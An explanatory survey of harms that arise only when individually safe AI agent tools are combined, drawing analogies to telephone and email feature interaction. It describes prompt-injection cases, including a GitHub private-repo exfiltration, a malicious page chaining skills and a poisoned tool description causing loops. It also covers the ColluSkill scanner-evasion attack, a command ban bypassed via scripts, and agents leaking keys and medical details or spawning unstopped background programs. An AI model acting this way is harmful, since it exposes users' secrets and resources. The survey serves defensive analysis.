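# Harms that arise only when individually safe AI agent tools are combined

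## What counts as a harm caused by combining tools

A compositional harm is damage that an AI agent can cause only when it has several tools at once. Each tool may be safe on its own. For example, one tool might copy files between folders and another might publish a folder on the web. Together they can make a secret key public, which neither could do alone. Safety reviewers mostly examine tools one at a time, so they can miss such a harm even when every reviewer does the job properly. Telephone engineers ran into the same difficulty in the 1980s and named it the feature interaction problem.

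### Agents, tools and skills

An agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. The model only writes text. In the cycle described in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. An ordinary program, the interpreter, then carries out the call, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This cycle may repeat several times before the user gets a reply. The host consists of the model, the program running it and any built-in tools.

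Developers can add tools to a host through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and the latest version of the specification dates from 28 July 2026 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model finds and invokes them based on its own reading of the request, but recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. Thousands of MCP servers exist, and one agent can easily have tools from developers who have never heard of each other.

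Skills are the other common way to extend an agent. In the Agent Skills format, a skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also contain scripts and reference documents. The agent keeps each skill's name and description in context and loads the full instructions when a task needs them. A skill works with the permissions that the user gave the host. Its author can declare which tools it needs, but the security model in *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) assumes that this declaration does not confine the skill.

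Vetting is a safety review of one tool or skill on its own. Gandhi and colleagues examined the available scanners, including Cisco's Skill Scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, and found that most check skills one at a time. But users install skills from different authors at different times, and no one may ever have reviewed the whole collection together.

Prompt injection is text in outside data that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. It works because a web page or an email fetched by a tool enters the same stream of text as the user's request. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on the code-sharing site GitHub in which injected instructions led an agent to read files from a private repository and publish them in a public one. Tool combinations can also cause harm without an attacker, although much of the research on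 them starts from an attack of this sort.

### A leaked key with no attacker

Adam and colleagues at Brown University describe an accident that involves only a developer and an agent. The developer asks the agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an older one, and later to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains an API key, which is in effect a password that lets software use an online service. The agent copies the file with one tool call and uses another to run git, the program that records versions of code and uploads them. The upload makes the key public, along with everything else in the folder.

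The researchers saw this happen in a test with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2025. They had told the agent that the file held a key.

It was reasonable to approve both the file tool and the git tool. The file tool reads and writes files on the user's own machine, and its reviewer would check that it does what its description promises and opens no network connection. Copying settings from an old project into a new one is routine, and a reviewer who rejected the tool because some file might hold a secret would have to reject every file tool. The git tool does use the network, but its whole purpose is to upload code. Its reviewer would check that it uploads the project the user named to the place the user named, which it did in the accident.

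Closer review of either tool would not have prevented the leak. In a second version of the test, the configuration file holds nothing more sensitive than a setting that makes a program print extra detail when it crashes. The agent makes the same calls in the same order, and the result is what the developer wanted. Whether those calls cause a leak depends on the contents of a file that neither reviewer will ever see. Adam and colleagues conclude that no single fixed rule can separate the two versions, short of a blanket restriction such as cutting off the network, which they expect users to switch off quickly so they can get on with their work.

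The researchers recorded a session and replayed it to compare ways of protecting the user. The accident therefore shows that the leak can happen with a real model, which is enough for a definition, but it doesn't show how often the leak happens.

### The definition and the removal test

A harm can be attributed to combining tools only if the host, the task and the policy stay the same. The task includes the user's request and the data and permissions involved. The policy is a stated rule about which outcomes are forbidden, and "individually safe" has no meaning without one. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) list ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network, and count a skill as individually safe if its own capabilities complete none of them. The same skill might be unsafe under a different list.

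Now let S be a set of tools and f a forbidden outcome. Write R(S) for everything the host could bring about on the task with the tools in S, over all the sequences of calls that the interpreter would carry out. The set S can violate the policy if f is in R(S). The outcome f is a compositional harm of S if three conditions hold:

- S contains at least two tools;
- f is in R(S);
- f is not in R(S′) for any proper subset S′ of S, including the empty set, which stands for the host with nothing added.

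A set of tools that meets these conditions is a minimal unsafe set, meaning that it can violate the policy but no longer can if any one tool is removed. If the policy forbids several outcomes, the conditions apply to each outcome separately. Otherwise, a single tool that can delete the user's files would hide that two others can leak them together.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a formal version of the definition. It models capabilities that combine by rules, such as "u and v together give f". The reach of a starting set is its closure, meaning everything obtainable by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Every subset of a safe set is safe, because removing tools never adds to what an agent can reach. To show that a harmful capability f requires the whole set, it is therefore enough to check that the full set reaches f and that removing any single tool puts f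 out of reach. For ten tools, this takes eleven checks (the full set and ten removals), compared with 1,024 for a search through every subset.

In the accident, the key becomes public when the agent has both tools. Without the file tool, the key stays in the old project and the agent publishes a new project that lacks it. Without the git tool, the agent copies the key from one private folder to another and nobody outside sees it. By this test, the leak is compositional, provided that the host cannot copy or publish files by itself and that the git tool works only inside the new project's folder. The result depends on an accurate description of what each tool can reach. For example, a git tool that can also work in the old project's folder could publish the key from there without the file tool.

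Doshi and colleagues give another example without an attacker, a calendar agent with three tools: one lists events, one changes them and one sends email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in the email telling colleagues about the change. The removal test excludes the tool that changes events, even though the agent used it, because without it the agent could still read the appointment's title and email it to someone. If the agent can learn the title only by listing events, the listing tool and the email tool form a minimal unsafe pair. If the calendar instead passes the title to the agent in the message that starts the job, the agent can leak it with the email tool alone, so the harm isn't compositional.

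### What can happen and what does happen

A combination of tools can make a harm possible without any agent ever carrying it out. Wang and colleagues call a pair of skills a candidate if their pooled capabilities match a forbidden pattern, and they measure separately whether a model actually issues the calls.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a path as a sequence of skill calls in which something one skill produces affects a later step. The risk of a path is a × q, where a is the probability that the agent takes the path in a given context and q is the probability that the path then ends in the harmful state. If an agent takes a path in 2 runs out of 100, and half of those runs end in a leak, the risk is 1%. A language model that samples its words at random gives almost any request some tiny probability, so what an agent can reach has to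 depend on what the interpreter and the permissions would allow, regardless of how likely the model is to request it.

The distinction matters for remedies. Better training may lower *a* to nearly zero, but it doesn't change the reach of the model's tools, and the improvement doesn't carry over to the next model in the same host. Removing a tool or a permission does change the reach.

It also matters for testing, because frequency does not obey the subset rule. Wang and colleagues asked six models to download and run a program, keeping the request fixed and varying only the skills described in the prompt. The models complied in 17 of 18 runs with no skills installed and in 11 of 18 with a pair of skills whose combined capabilities matched the request. These were written replies with no tools running, and 18 runs is a small sample, but the result is a clear warning that adding skills can coincide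 with less harmful behaviour. To show that a combination makes a harm more frequent, researchers have to run the agent with each part alone and compare the results with those for the combination, as Xie and colleagues do.

### Neighbouring failures

A harm that involves tools is usually not a compositional one. The harm most often mistaken for a compositional one comes from a single bad tool. Gandhi and colleagues distinguish a vulnerable skill, which has a weakness its author left in by mistake, from a malicious skill, which its author made harmful on purpose. Adam and colleagues give the example of a file-writing function that also reports the size of each file to an outside server, which its description omits. This may be a leak for someone working on secret code, and it would happen even if the function were the only tool in the host. A diligent reviewer could find it by examining that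 tool alone.

Whether a harm is compositional does not depend on intent. Gandhi and colleagues describe ColluSkill, an attack by another research group that splits a malicious payload across several interdependent skills so that scanners that check one skill at a time miss it. If the payload works only when all the pieces are present, the harm is compositional by the removal test, even though every piece was written maliciously.

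Errors that accumulate over a long job are a separate problem. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, independently each time, has about a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. Making each step more reliable reduces this risk, but it would not have helped the developer with the API key, because the agent copied the right file and published the right project. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions between the ways tool use goes wrong: an agent can choose the wrong tool, pass it unsafe arguments, trust malicious output, or combine plausible calls into an unsafe workflow, which is the only one of the four that requires every call to look right.

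Harms can also arise among several agents. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue that agents provably safe on their own can behave unsafely as a group. Spera's central theorem also concerns two agents that pool their capabilities. The mathematics is close to that of two tools in one host, but the practical problem differs because several models are making choices, and one may treat another's message as an order. Jing and colleagues therefore treat the boundary between agents separately from the boundary between an agent and its tools. If a host calls a second agent as it would a tool, the definition can treat that agent as a tool, as long as the agent's reach includes everything it can do with its own tools.

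### Hard cases

The most serious objection to the definition concerns the command shell, a text interface that can run any program on a machine. Many coding agents have one built in. An agent with an unrestricted shell and a network connection can copy a configuration file, run git and upload the result before anyone adds a tool. The leak is therefore already in R(∅), which is what the host can reach with no added tools. No set of added tools can then be minimal for that outcome, so the definition never counts the leak as compositional.

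The objection applies to the accident itself. The agent that Adam and colleagues describe ran its git commands in the shell. The developer loses the same key whatever commands that tool accepted, but the leak needed both tools only if it accepted only git commands. If it accepted any command, it could have done the copying too, and the agent merely happened to pick the file tool.

The objection applies more strongly to skills than to tools, because a skill consists largely of instructions and borrows the host's permissions. When Wang and colleagues tested whether models would issue dangerous calls, they gave every model a shell and a file reader regardless of which skills were in the prompt, so the skills could affect which calls a model issued but add little to what it was able to do.

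The best reply is to accept that conclusion. With an open shell, the danger comes from the host, and uninstalling the file tool won't make the user safe. Such a host is also hard to reason about. Franco and Gershenson prove that once an agent can run arbitrary programs, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it will run one equivalent to a given dangerous program. With limits on memory and running time, the question becomes decidable in principle but remains intractable. In such a host, a combination of skills can matter only by making the harm more frequent, and a researcher who claims that it does should compare the rates of harm with and without the combination.

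Many shells have limits, however, and for these the definition is useful again. For example, a host's shell may be able to read the user's files but have no network access. Adding a tool that posts text to a website lets the agent read a secret with the shell and send it with the tool. If the shell counts as part of the host, the one added tool makes the harm possible, so no combination of tools is involved. If the shell counts as a tool, the two form a minimal unsafe pair. Either classification is legitimate if it is stated explicitly. A user deciding what to install will want to treat the shell as part of a fixed host, while the host's designer will want to count it as a tool. A reviewer who approved the posting tool without considering this host had no reason to object under either classification.

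An email tool that can both search the inbox and write to strangers can leak a private message on its own, so the harm is not compositional, and vetting has a fair chance of catching it. Wang and colleagues' scanner flags a skill with both capabilities when it checks skills individually, before it looks at any pairs. If the developer splits the same code into an inbox reader and a mail sender, the harm becomes compositional, even though the agent can do nothing it couldn't do before. Since packaging affects whether a harm counts as compositional, the sensible unit is the smallest thing that a user can install or switch off separately. If an MCP server's tools can only be installed or switched off together, the unit is the server.

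The definition requires more than one tool, so it excludes harms that come from combining calls to a single tool. For example, one query to a hospital database might return patients' names with their record numbers, and another might return record numbers with diagnoses. Either answer might be acceptable by itself, but together they reveal who has which disease. Excluding this case seems right, because a reviewer with only the query tool could discover the problem by trying sequences of queries. If the reviewer missed it by trying one query at a time, the review would be at fault.

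The last case needs hostile text as well as tools. Gandhi and colleagues imagine a backup skill that saves login keys into a shared folder, and a debugging skill by another author that uploads recent files from that folder to a public site when it prepares a support bundle. A malicious web page induces the agent to run them in that order. The page is not a tool, so it counts as part of the task and stays in place while each skill is removed in turn. If the host can do neither job by itself, removing either skill prevents the leak, because the keys are either never saved to the folder or never uploaded, so the pair is minimal.

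Without the page, the same skills could still cause the leak, because a user could ask for a backup and later for a support bundle. The page makes that path more likely, which means a larger a in the formula of Xie and colleagues. Wang and colleagues treat hostile text similarly. They borrow the "lethal trifecta" of the software developer Simon Willison, who warned against giving one agent private data, exposure to untrusted content and a channel to the outside. Their scanner checks for the private data and the outside channel, while their live tests use untrusted content to deliver attacks.

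Whether the tool that fetched the page belongs in the minimal set depends on the policy's wording. If the policy forbids any disclosure of login keys, the minimal set contains only the two skills. If it forbids only disclosures directed by an outsider, and the outsider's text can arrive only through the fetching tool, the minimal set also includes that tool.

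## Feature interaction in telephone and email systems

A telephone switch connects one line to another. In the 1960s telephone companies began to run their switches by computer, which let them sell extra functions written in software, such as call forwarding and three-way calling. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) describes such a system as B + F1 + F2 + F3 and so on, where B is the basic service, each F is a feature, and the plus sign is the method engineers use to combine them. Each feature is easy to describe and add. The interactions are hard to see because they arise from the method of combining features, which nobody describes in the same detail.

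Different developers usually wrote the features, at different times. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues report in *Feature interaction* (2002) that developers mostly tested each feature alone or with one particular service. But all the features modified the same thing, an ordinary call between people, and Zave says this is why interactions are so common in telephony.

Zave's web page *About Feature Interaction* dates recognition of the problem to the early 1980s. Bowen and colleagues named it in a 1989 conference paper. By then engineers had a manual procedure for handling it. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989) describes going through the existing features one at a time and working out how a new one should behave with each. Its example is automatic callback, which monitors a busy line and rings the caller back when the line is free. If the person being called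 has call waiting, the caller can use automatic callback only when that person already has a second call waiting, because otherwise the caller doesn't get a busy signal.

The number of feature pairs to check grows quickly as features are added. Bredereke's *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?* lists 38 features in the first standard set for the intelligent network, an international scheme for adding services to telephone switches. Those features make 703 pairs, and telephone companies also had hundreds of proprietary features. Griffeth's *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (1996) counts the interactions that engineers had specified among eight common features, including call waiting, three-way calling and the 911 emergency service. Twenty of the 28 pairs had at least one interaction, and there were 37 in all. Engineers had already found these interactions and written rules for them, so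 the count is better evidence of how much telephone users had to learn than of how often calls went wrong.

### Call waiting and call forwarding

Suppose Bob subscribes to two features. Call waiting lets him take a second call while he is on the phone. He hears a tone, and the new caller hears ringing instead of a busy signal. Call forwarding on busy sends the new caller to another number, perhaps a colleague's.

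Suppose Bob has both call waiting and call forwarding on busy. When Alice rings, his line is free, so he answers and neither feature is triggered. If Carol then rings while Bob is still talking to Alice, the busy line triggers both features, but the switch can't carry out both. It can either play Bob the call-waiting tone or forward Carol's call as he asked. Either way, as Calder and colleagues note, the user doesn't get what he expected. Turner and Magill (2013) still used this pair to introduce the subject a decade later, in *Special issue on feature interaction in communications and software systems*.

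A priority rule helps only if call waiting comes before call forwarding. Suppose Dan rings while Bob has Alice on the line and Carol on hold. Call waiting can't take a third call, so the switch can forward Dan's, and both features are of some use. If call forwarding comes first, the switch forwards every call that arrives while the line is busy, and Bob pays for a call waiting feature that never operates. Neither feature's description indicates which order an engineer should choose.

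The API key leak was a new outcome that neither tool could produce alone, whereas here Bob has lost something he had before. Both are feature interactions, because the term covers any change that the presence of one feature causes in how another feature behaves or in what the system does.

Bredereke points out that even on its own, call forwarding removes behaviour as well as adding it, because the switch stops connecting callers to the number they dialled and connects them to a different one. Calder and colleagues call such additions non-monotonic and regard them as a basic difficulty of the field. An agent's tools are usually simpler. A tool does nothing until the model calls it, so installing one doesn't reduce what the others can reach, and Spera's rule that every subset of a safe set is safe relies on this. A telephone feature, by contrast, starts by itself whenever its triggering event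 occurs, so removing one can bring back a behaviour it was suppressing, including an unsafe one.

### Call screening and call forwarding

The other classic case involves three people, A, B and C. A subscribes to originating call screening, which blocks outgoing calls to any number on a list, and C's number is on the list. When A dials C, the switch finds C's number on the list and blocks the call.

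Next, A dials B. B's number isn't on the list, so the switch puts the call through. B has forwarded all calls to C, so C's phone rings and C answers. A is now talking to someone the list was supposed to block. Both features worked correctly, since one checked the number A dialled and the other forwarded the call as B had requested. If the switch refused to forward the call, B's call forwarding would fail.

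In *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, Au and Atlee (1997) identify the failure by recording physical and logical connections separately. In this call, A is physically connected to B, and B to C, but A is also logically connected to C. Screening relies on the switch having checked every number to which A is logically connected, and the switch checked only B.

The same thing can happen at the receiving end. In one of Zave's examples, Carol blocks calls from Alice, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol. When Alice calls Bob, his forwarding feature replaces her number with his own because he is responsible for the second leg of the call. The call then appears to come from Bob and gets past Carol's block. If Carol misses it and uses a feature that returns the last call, the switch rings Bob's number and forwards the call back to her.

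Bredereke's remedy is to specify the device, the human and the human's current role separately, rather than treat a telephone number as if it identified a person. A screening list must then explicitly apply to one of the three. In a case study, this removed the interaction between screening and forwarding. It also produced two kinds of screening list, one for devices and one for user roles, which contradicted each other until Bredereke added a feature to reconcile them.

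Under the removal test from the previous section, screening and forwarding are not a minimal unsafe set. Removing forwarding stops A from reaching C, but removing screening lets A dial C directly. The basic telephone service always allowed that call, and only screening prohibited it. It makes more sense to treat screening as a safeguard built into the host, and forwarding as a way around it. An agent host that checks every email recipient against a list of approved addresses has the same weakness if one of those addresses forwards its mail.

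### The 1993 benchmark

Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues (1993) collected and sorted such examples in *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond*. "IN" is the intelligent network, which was meant to let competing suppliers introduce new features quickly. The researchers saw interactions as a major obstacle to that. Their collection gave other researchers a common set of cases for comparing methods.

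The version published in a 1994 book has 22 numbered examples, which Au and Atlee count as 23 interactions because one example has two parts. It groups the examples by the number of users and network components involved, with a separate group for clashes between customers' features and the telephone company's own systems.

| Who and what is involved | Numbered examples | A case from the group |
|---|---|---|
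| One user, one component | 5 | Call waiting and three-way calling each need a bridge, and the line has only one |
| One user, several components | 3 | Calling-card service and voice mail both use the "#" key |
| Several users, one component | 2 | A forwards A's own phone to a number on A's screening list, then dials A's own number |
| Several users, several components | 8 | A and B forward their phones to each other, and a call to either goes round in a loop |
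| Customer features and system features | 4 | Long-distance calling and a charge per message |

The "#" key has conflicting meanings when someone uses a calling card to phone a voice mailbox. In the voice mail system, "#" marks the end of the mailbox number or the password. The calling-card service treats it as a request to end the call and start another without entering the card details again. So the caller types a password, presses "#" and loses the connection. According to Bredereke, Bell solved the problem by inventing a new signal, which required the caller to hold "#" down for at least two seconds.

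This arrangement is useful for planning tests. One company can reproduce the shortage of bridges on a single line of a single switch, but the forwarding loop needs two subscribers, each with a sensible setting, who may be customers of different companies.

Cameron and colleagues also sorted the examples into three categories by cause. One category, violated assumptions, covers assumptions about names, what data will be available, and who controls the call. The screening case belongs in this category because the feature works only if the number dialled is the number reached.

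One form of limited network support is that a telephone can send only a few signals. Briefly pressing the hook, known as a "flash", is the command for both call waiting and three-way calling. Griffeth lists four things it can mean, depending on the context: get a dial tone for a new call, add someone to the current call, switch to the call on hold, or drop the last person added. Communication between the network's own components can also be limited. In Bredereke's example, call screening looks up its list in a database, and a pizza chain's single national number uses a database to find the nearest branch. If the switch allows only one query per call, to protect against endless loops, a customer who subscribes to screening can't order a pizza through that number.

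The remaining heading covers the intrinsic problems of distributed systems, in which several parts act at once and compete for resources. Suppose A calls B, finds the line busy and turns on automatic callback. When B hangs up, the network starts to connect A to B just as B uses automatic recall to return A's call. Each feature gets a busy signal from the other person's line, both users may choose to try again, and the collision can repeat. The shortage of bridges also belongs under this heading because it is a contest for resources, even though it involves one user and one switch. The two classifications are therefore independent, and an engineer needs both to describe a case properly.

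New technology reduced some of these causes more than others. Bredereke reports that Kolberg and Magill checked the benchmark against TINA, a proposed replacement for the existing telephone architecture. Forwarding loops, the collision between callback and recall, and the conflict between showing and hiding a caller's number were still possible. The interactions that remained came from violated assumptions or conflicting goals. Zave similarly expected internet telephony to ease the shortage of signals but not the other common causes. Agent tools can exchange any amount of text, so those other causes are presumably the ones that matter for them.

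### Email: clear text and a revealed name

Email components have even less in common than telephone features. People who may never have met write filters, automatic replies and security features years apart, and agree only on the message format and delivery rules. Robert Hall modelled ten common email features and looked for interactions, partly by intuition and partly by simulation. He presented the model at a workshop in 2000, and the full account, published in 2005, lists 27 interactions. *Generalising Feature Interactions in Email* (Calder and Miller, 2003) develops a more detailed version of the model for automated checking.

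Hall also worked out the most natural repair for each undesirable behaviour and found that nine of the ten features would need revision after being combined. This is more troubling than the count of 27 because it means a developer couldn't finish one feature without knowing what the others would be, even though email was an old and settled technology by then.

The email case closest to the leaked API key involves encryption. Suppose Alice encrypts a message so that only Bob can read it. Bob's mail program automatically decrypts incoming messages, and he has set it to forward his mail to Carol while he is away.

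1. Alice's program encrypts the message with Bob's public key and sends it. Anyone who intercepts it sees only scrambled text.
2. Bob's program decrypts the message with his private key and puts the readable text in his mailbox.
3. The forwarding feature sends Carol what is in the mailbox. The message crosses the network a second time, in clear text.

Alice gets no sign that this has happened. If the message is forwarded before it is decrypted, Carol can't read it because she has no key, so it stays secret but the forwarding is useless. Encrypting the message again for Carol would protect it on the network, but it would still give the text to someone Alice didn't choose.

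Decryption and forwarding are a minimal unsafe set under the removal test if Alice's encrypted message is a fixed part of the task and the policy is that its contents must never leave Bob's machine in clear text. Turning off either feature prevents a violation, because the message is then either forwarded still encrypted or not forwarded at all.

In Zave's email example, Bob writes to Alice through a remailer, a service that hides his address, so she knows him only as anon@remailer. He then goes on vacation and turns on an automatic reply. When Alice writes to the anonymous address, the remailer forwards her message to Bob's real one, and the automatic reply goes directly to her, revealing his real address.

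### Interactions that people want

Zave thinks most of the literature wrongly assumes that every interaction is bad. In one counterexample, a doctor phones patients from home, and an identification feature displays the medical practice's number instead of the home number. If a patient calls back later, a second feature on the practice number finds the doctor wherever he is. If the home number had been displayed, the returned call would have gone to his house even if he had gone out. Together the features do something useful that neither does alone, so they interact in the same sense as the harmful pairs.

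Researchers have defined feature interaction in different ways. Braithwaite and Atlee, in *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions*, defined the problem as a new feature disrupting existing ones. Au and Atlee later used a neutral definition, in which two features interact if one behaves differently when the other is present. They added that features interact by definition, because a feature's purpose is to modify a service.

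Calder and colleagues describe a common formal test for feature interaction. If feature F1 has property φ1 and feature F2 has property φ2, the features interact when their combination does not satisfy φ1 ∧ φ2, meaning both properties at once. For example, caller display is meant to show the caller's number to the person called, while number blocking is meant to hide it. No system can do both, so the two features interact. This interaction is intended, because the purpose of number blocking is to defeat caller display.

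The test can also miss a harm. In the encryption case, Bob's decryption feature must give him readable mail, and his forwarding feature must get his mail to Carol. Both features meet these requirements, yet the message leaks. The leak violates a third requirement, that encrypted text must not leave the machine in decrypted form, which a checker can't apply unless somebody has written it down.

Some methods don't use statements of intent and instead look for general signs of trouble, such as a deadlock, in which parts of the system wait for each other and none can proceed. Calder and colleagues think these methods may be better at finding interactions that nobody predicted, although a message can leak without causing a deadlock.

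Zave accepts only two general rules for judging feature interactions. An inconsistency is always bad, and so is a violation of a well-established principle that applies to the whole system, but telephony has few such principles. Beyond these rules, whether an interaction is bad is often subjective. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. The switch has the same settings in the following two situations, but a call to Alice should reach Carol's phone only in the first, where Alice is on vacation and Bob is her secretary, who is working at Carol's desk today. In the second, Bob is on vacation, Alice is borrowing his office, and Carol is his secretary, so Alice's callers would get Bob's secretary.

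The copied configuration file in the previous section posed the same difficulty. In *Secrets of call forwarding*, Zave recommends studying the human situations a feature is meant to serve, and argues that this can settle what the feature should do even in cases that look ambiguous. That seems right, but someone who knows the users has to do this work, and it has to come before any automatic search for bad combinations.

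### What a decade of research achieved

In *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems*, Cameron and Velthuijsen (1993) grouped approaches by whether they avoid, detect or resolve interactions, and judged all of them partial solutions. Calder and colleagues reviewed the field again about a decade later and grouped it by type of work.

Software engineering approaches change how companies develop features. Some supply an architecture that restricts designers to safe arrangements. Others filter out unlikely combinations early so experts can spend their time on the rest. Formal methods describe features mathematically and search the descriptions for conflicts, for instance by model checking, which explores the states a system can reach. On-line techniques work during calls, using either a manager that decides which feature acts or negotiation between the features.

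For every publication on on-line techniques, there were roughly two on software engineering and four on formal methods. The results were disappointing. Few operational systems used on-line techniques, and researchers had rarely tried out the software processes in case studies. Most experiments were small and looked for interactions the experimenters already knew about. Calder and colleagues thought it too simple to conclude that "the problem is still unresolved and we have failed thus far", because formal work had greatly improved people's understanding of the problem and two detection contests had turned up unexpected interactions. Telephone companies were also reluctant to discuss their methods, so some successes may never have become public.

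In their review, Calder and colleagues predicted that deregulation would let outside businesses offer many more services on a telephone network, and that competitors would keep the details secret. A company could still check its own services against one another before release, but not against other companies' services, which it might not even know existed. The researchers therefore expected on-line techniques to become more important, because "increasingly services will meet for the first time on the network". They expected this even though those techniques had not been very successful and the number of papers about them was falling. They hoped that services would be able to negotiate through agreed interfaces, with guidelines from earlier formal analysis.

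An agent with tools from several unrelated developers fits this description closely. The review also warns that a common format, which lets components call one another, doesn't prevent interactions between them, because it specifies the form of a request but little of what the component will do. This warning applies to standards such as MCP. Calder and colleagues thought that specifications of meaning were necessary but would be hard to write.

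The review predicted that the problem would spread well beyond telephones, to web services, household appliances and cars. In its car example, a thief hits the front of a parked car, and the safety system treats the blow as a crash and unlocks all the doors so that the passengers can get out. Carmakers can at least test a fixed set of features together, but the review predicted that they would lose this advantage once cars were connected to the internet and outside services could affect them.

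Calder and colleagues also asked who would be responsible when services from several companies failed together. It might be the companies that provided the services, the vendors who supplied them, the network operator or even the users. They considered this question fundamental to future technical work because the answer would decide where any protection had to go. They expected social, commercial and possibly legal forces to settle the question.

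## The kinds of interaction between agent tools

A house full of networked appliances is more like an AI agent than a telephone exchange is. Kolberg, Magill and Wilson's *Compatibility Issues between Services supporting Networked Appliances* describes a homeowner who goes on vacation with two services switched on. A burglar alarm calls the police when it detects movement. A climate service lowers the blinds during the day to keep the house cool as cheaply as possible. The moving blinds set off the alarm, and the police come to an empty house. The two services interacted only through the room, without exchanging any messages.

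The researchers sorted cases like this into classes, starting from a classification of telephone interactions. They added a class for services that control the same appliance. They called it "multiple action", and it appears below as conflicting actions. They based the classes on worked examples and did not claim the list was complete.

| Class | What happens | Example in the house |
|---|---|---|
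| Shared trigger | One event starts two services whose actions conflict | A high temperature starts the air conditioning and also opens the windows |
| Sequential action | One service's action starts another service | The climate service lowers the blinds, which sets off the burglar alarm |
| Loop | A sequence of actions leads back to its own start | Cooling makes the house cold enough to start the heating, which makes it warm enough to start the cooling |
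| Missed trigger | One service's action prevents the event that would start another | The security service lowers the blinds, so the house never gets warm enough to start the air conditioning |
| Conflicting actions | Two services control the same appliance | One service turns lamps on so the house looks occupied, and another turns them off to save power |

Kolberg and colleagues expected shared triggers and loops mainly within a single service, since one company would normally supply the whole climate-control system and could test its heating against its cooling. Agent tools are smaller, so a user can easily install two that each do half of one job and whose developers never tested them together.

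The only counts by class come from telephone features. In *Hybrid Solutions for Feature Interaction Detection and Resolution*, Kolberg, Magill and colleagues examined ten features and found 49 interactions, of which 28 were shared triggers and 21 were sequential actions. They had built their methods for those two classes, so finding no missed triggers is weak evidence that there were none.

### Agent tools in the same classes

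Agents normally work by sequential action, because each tool's result helps the model choose the next call. The API key leak is one example, in which the key passed from the file tool to the git tool through the disk. In the calendar example, the title of the medical appointment passed through the model's input instead. The sequence can also run inside one server. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), a scan of about 10,000 MCP servers, describes a terminal server whose ban on certain commands fails when a banned command is inside a script.

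A shared trigger occurs when one request matches the descriptions of two skills. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up a project before release. One skill deletes temporary files, and another archives the logs, which are also temporary files. If the agent deletes first, the archive is empty. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) gives an example from blogging software. One plugin replaces the code "[:weather:]" and another turns ":]" into a smiley face. If the smiley plugin runs first, it breaks the weather code. Anyone who knew about both plugins could fix this by setting their order, but there are too many plugins for anyone to consider every combination.

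Actions can conflict when, for example, one skill makes a folder of documents private until a product launch and a publishing skill makes every finished document public. The launch skill did its job correctly, but its author assumed that nothing else would change the setting. Timing can also cause a conflict. In the house, the entertainment service may start recording a television show while the security service is using the same video recorder to film an intruder. Agent tools can also act on the same thing at the same time, because some hosts run several calls in parallel. The host in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) does so only when the calls are independent. This precaution depends on how well the host knows what each tool accesses, since two tools with unrelated names may write to the same file.

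*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes how an attacker can use a tool's description to trap an agent in a loop. The tool opens a database connection, and the attacker writes in its description that the agent must always refresh the session straight afterwards. Refreshing the session cancels the connection, so the agent's query fails. The agent then follows the same instructions again, and the query never runs. A tool's author could also write such a description by mistake.

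Most hosts limit how long a loop can last. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) lists limits of 40 rounds, 40 turns and 25 steps for three ways of running an agent. The host in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* also compares each call with the 20 most recent ones. If the agent repeats a call with the same tool and arguments after a warning, the host pauses and asks the user. This check catches only exact repeats, so a loop that used a new connection code on each attempt would continue until it reached the overall limit, by which time the agent may have sent 40 emails.

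A program started by an agent can also keep running after the agent's own loop ends, so a limit on the agent's turns does not stop it. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave agents access to email, files and the chat service Discord. The agents got into long conversations that used up resources, and in response to harmless requests they readily started background programs with no stopping condition.

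Missed triggers seemed harmless in the house, and Kolberg and colleagues left them out of the rest of their study. A later paper by Wilson, Magill and Kolberg, *An Online Approach for the Service Interaction Problem in Home Automation*, describes a case that comes close to a damaging missed trigger. A power-saving service turns off the heaters in an empty house during a cold spell, so the climate service can't warm the house and the water pipes freeze. This is strictly a conflicting action, because both services control the heaters, but the damage comes from the heaters not running.

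Missed triggers deserve more attention with agents because a safeguard may apply only when the agent makes a particular call. Doshi and colleagues propose a rule that their calendar agent must email every attendee directly after each event update. Suppose the user adds a tool that moves a meeting by deleting it and creating a new one. The agent no longer calls the update tool, so the rule never applies and nobody tells the attendees.

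Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Doshi and colleagues suggest, as a cautious option, forbidding the agent to send email after it has listed the user's events. If a developer also required the agent to send an email when events clash, the agent would have to list the events to find the clash, and the first rule would then forbid the email.

The removal test gives different results for these classes. The false alarm requires both the blinds and the burglar alarm, so the pair is a minimal unsafe set. The database loop likewise requires both the connection tool and the refresh tool. With conflicting actions and missed triggers, the user usually just loses a function. If the security service were uninstalled, the lamps would be off anyway, so the power-saving service causes no new outcome. Harms from shared triggers require both tools in some cases but not in others. Wasting power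 by cooling a house with open windows takes both actions, but the skill that deletes temporary files would destroy the logs even without the archiving skill.

### What one skill passes to the next

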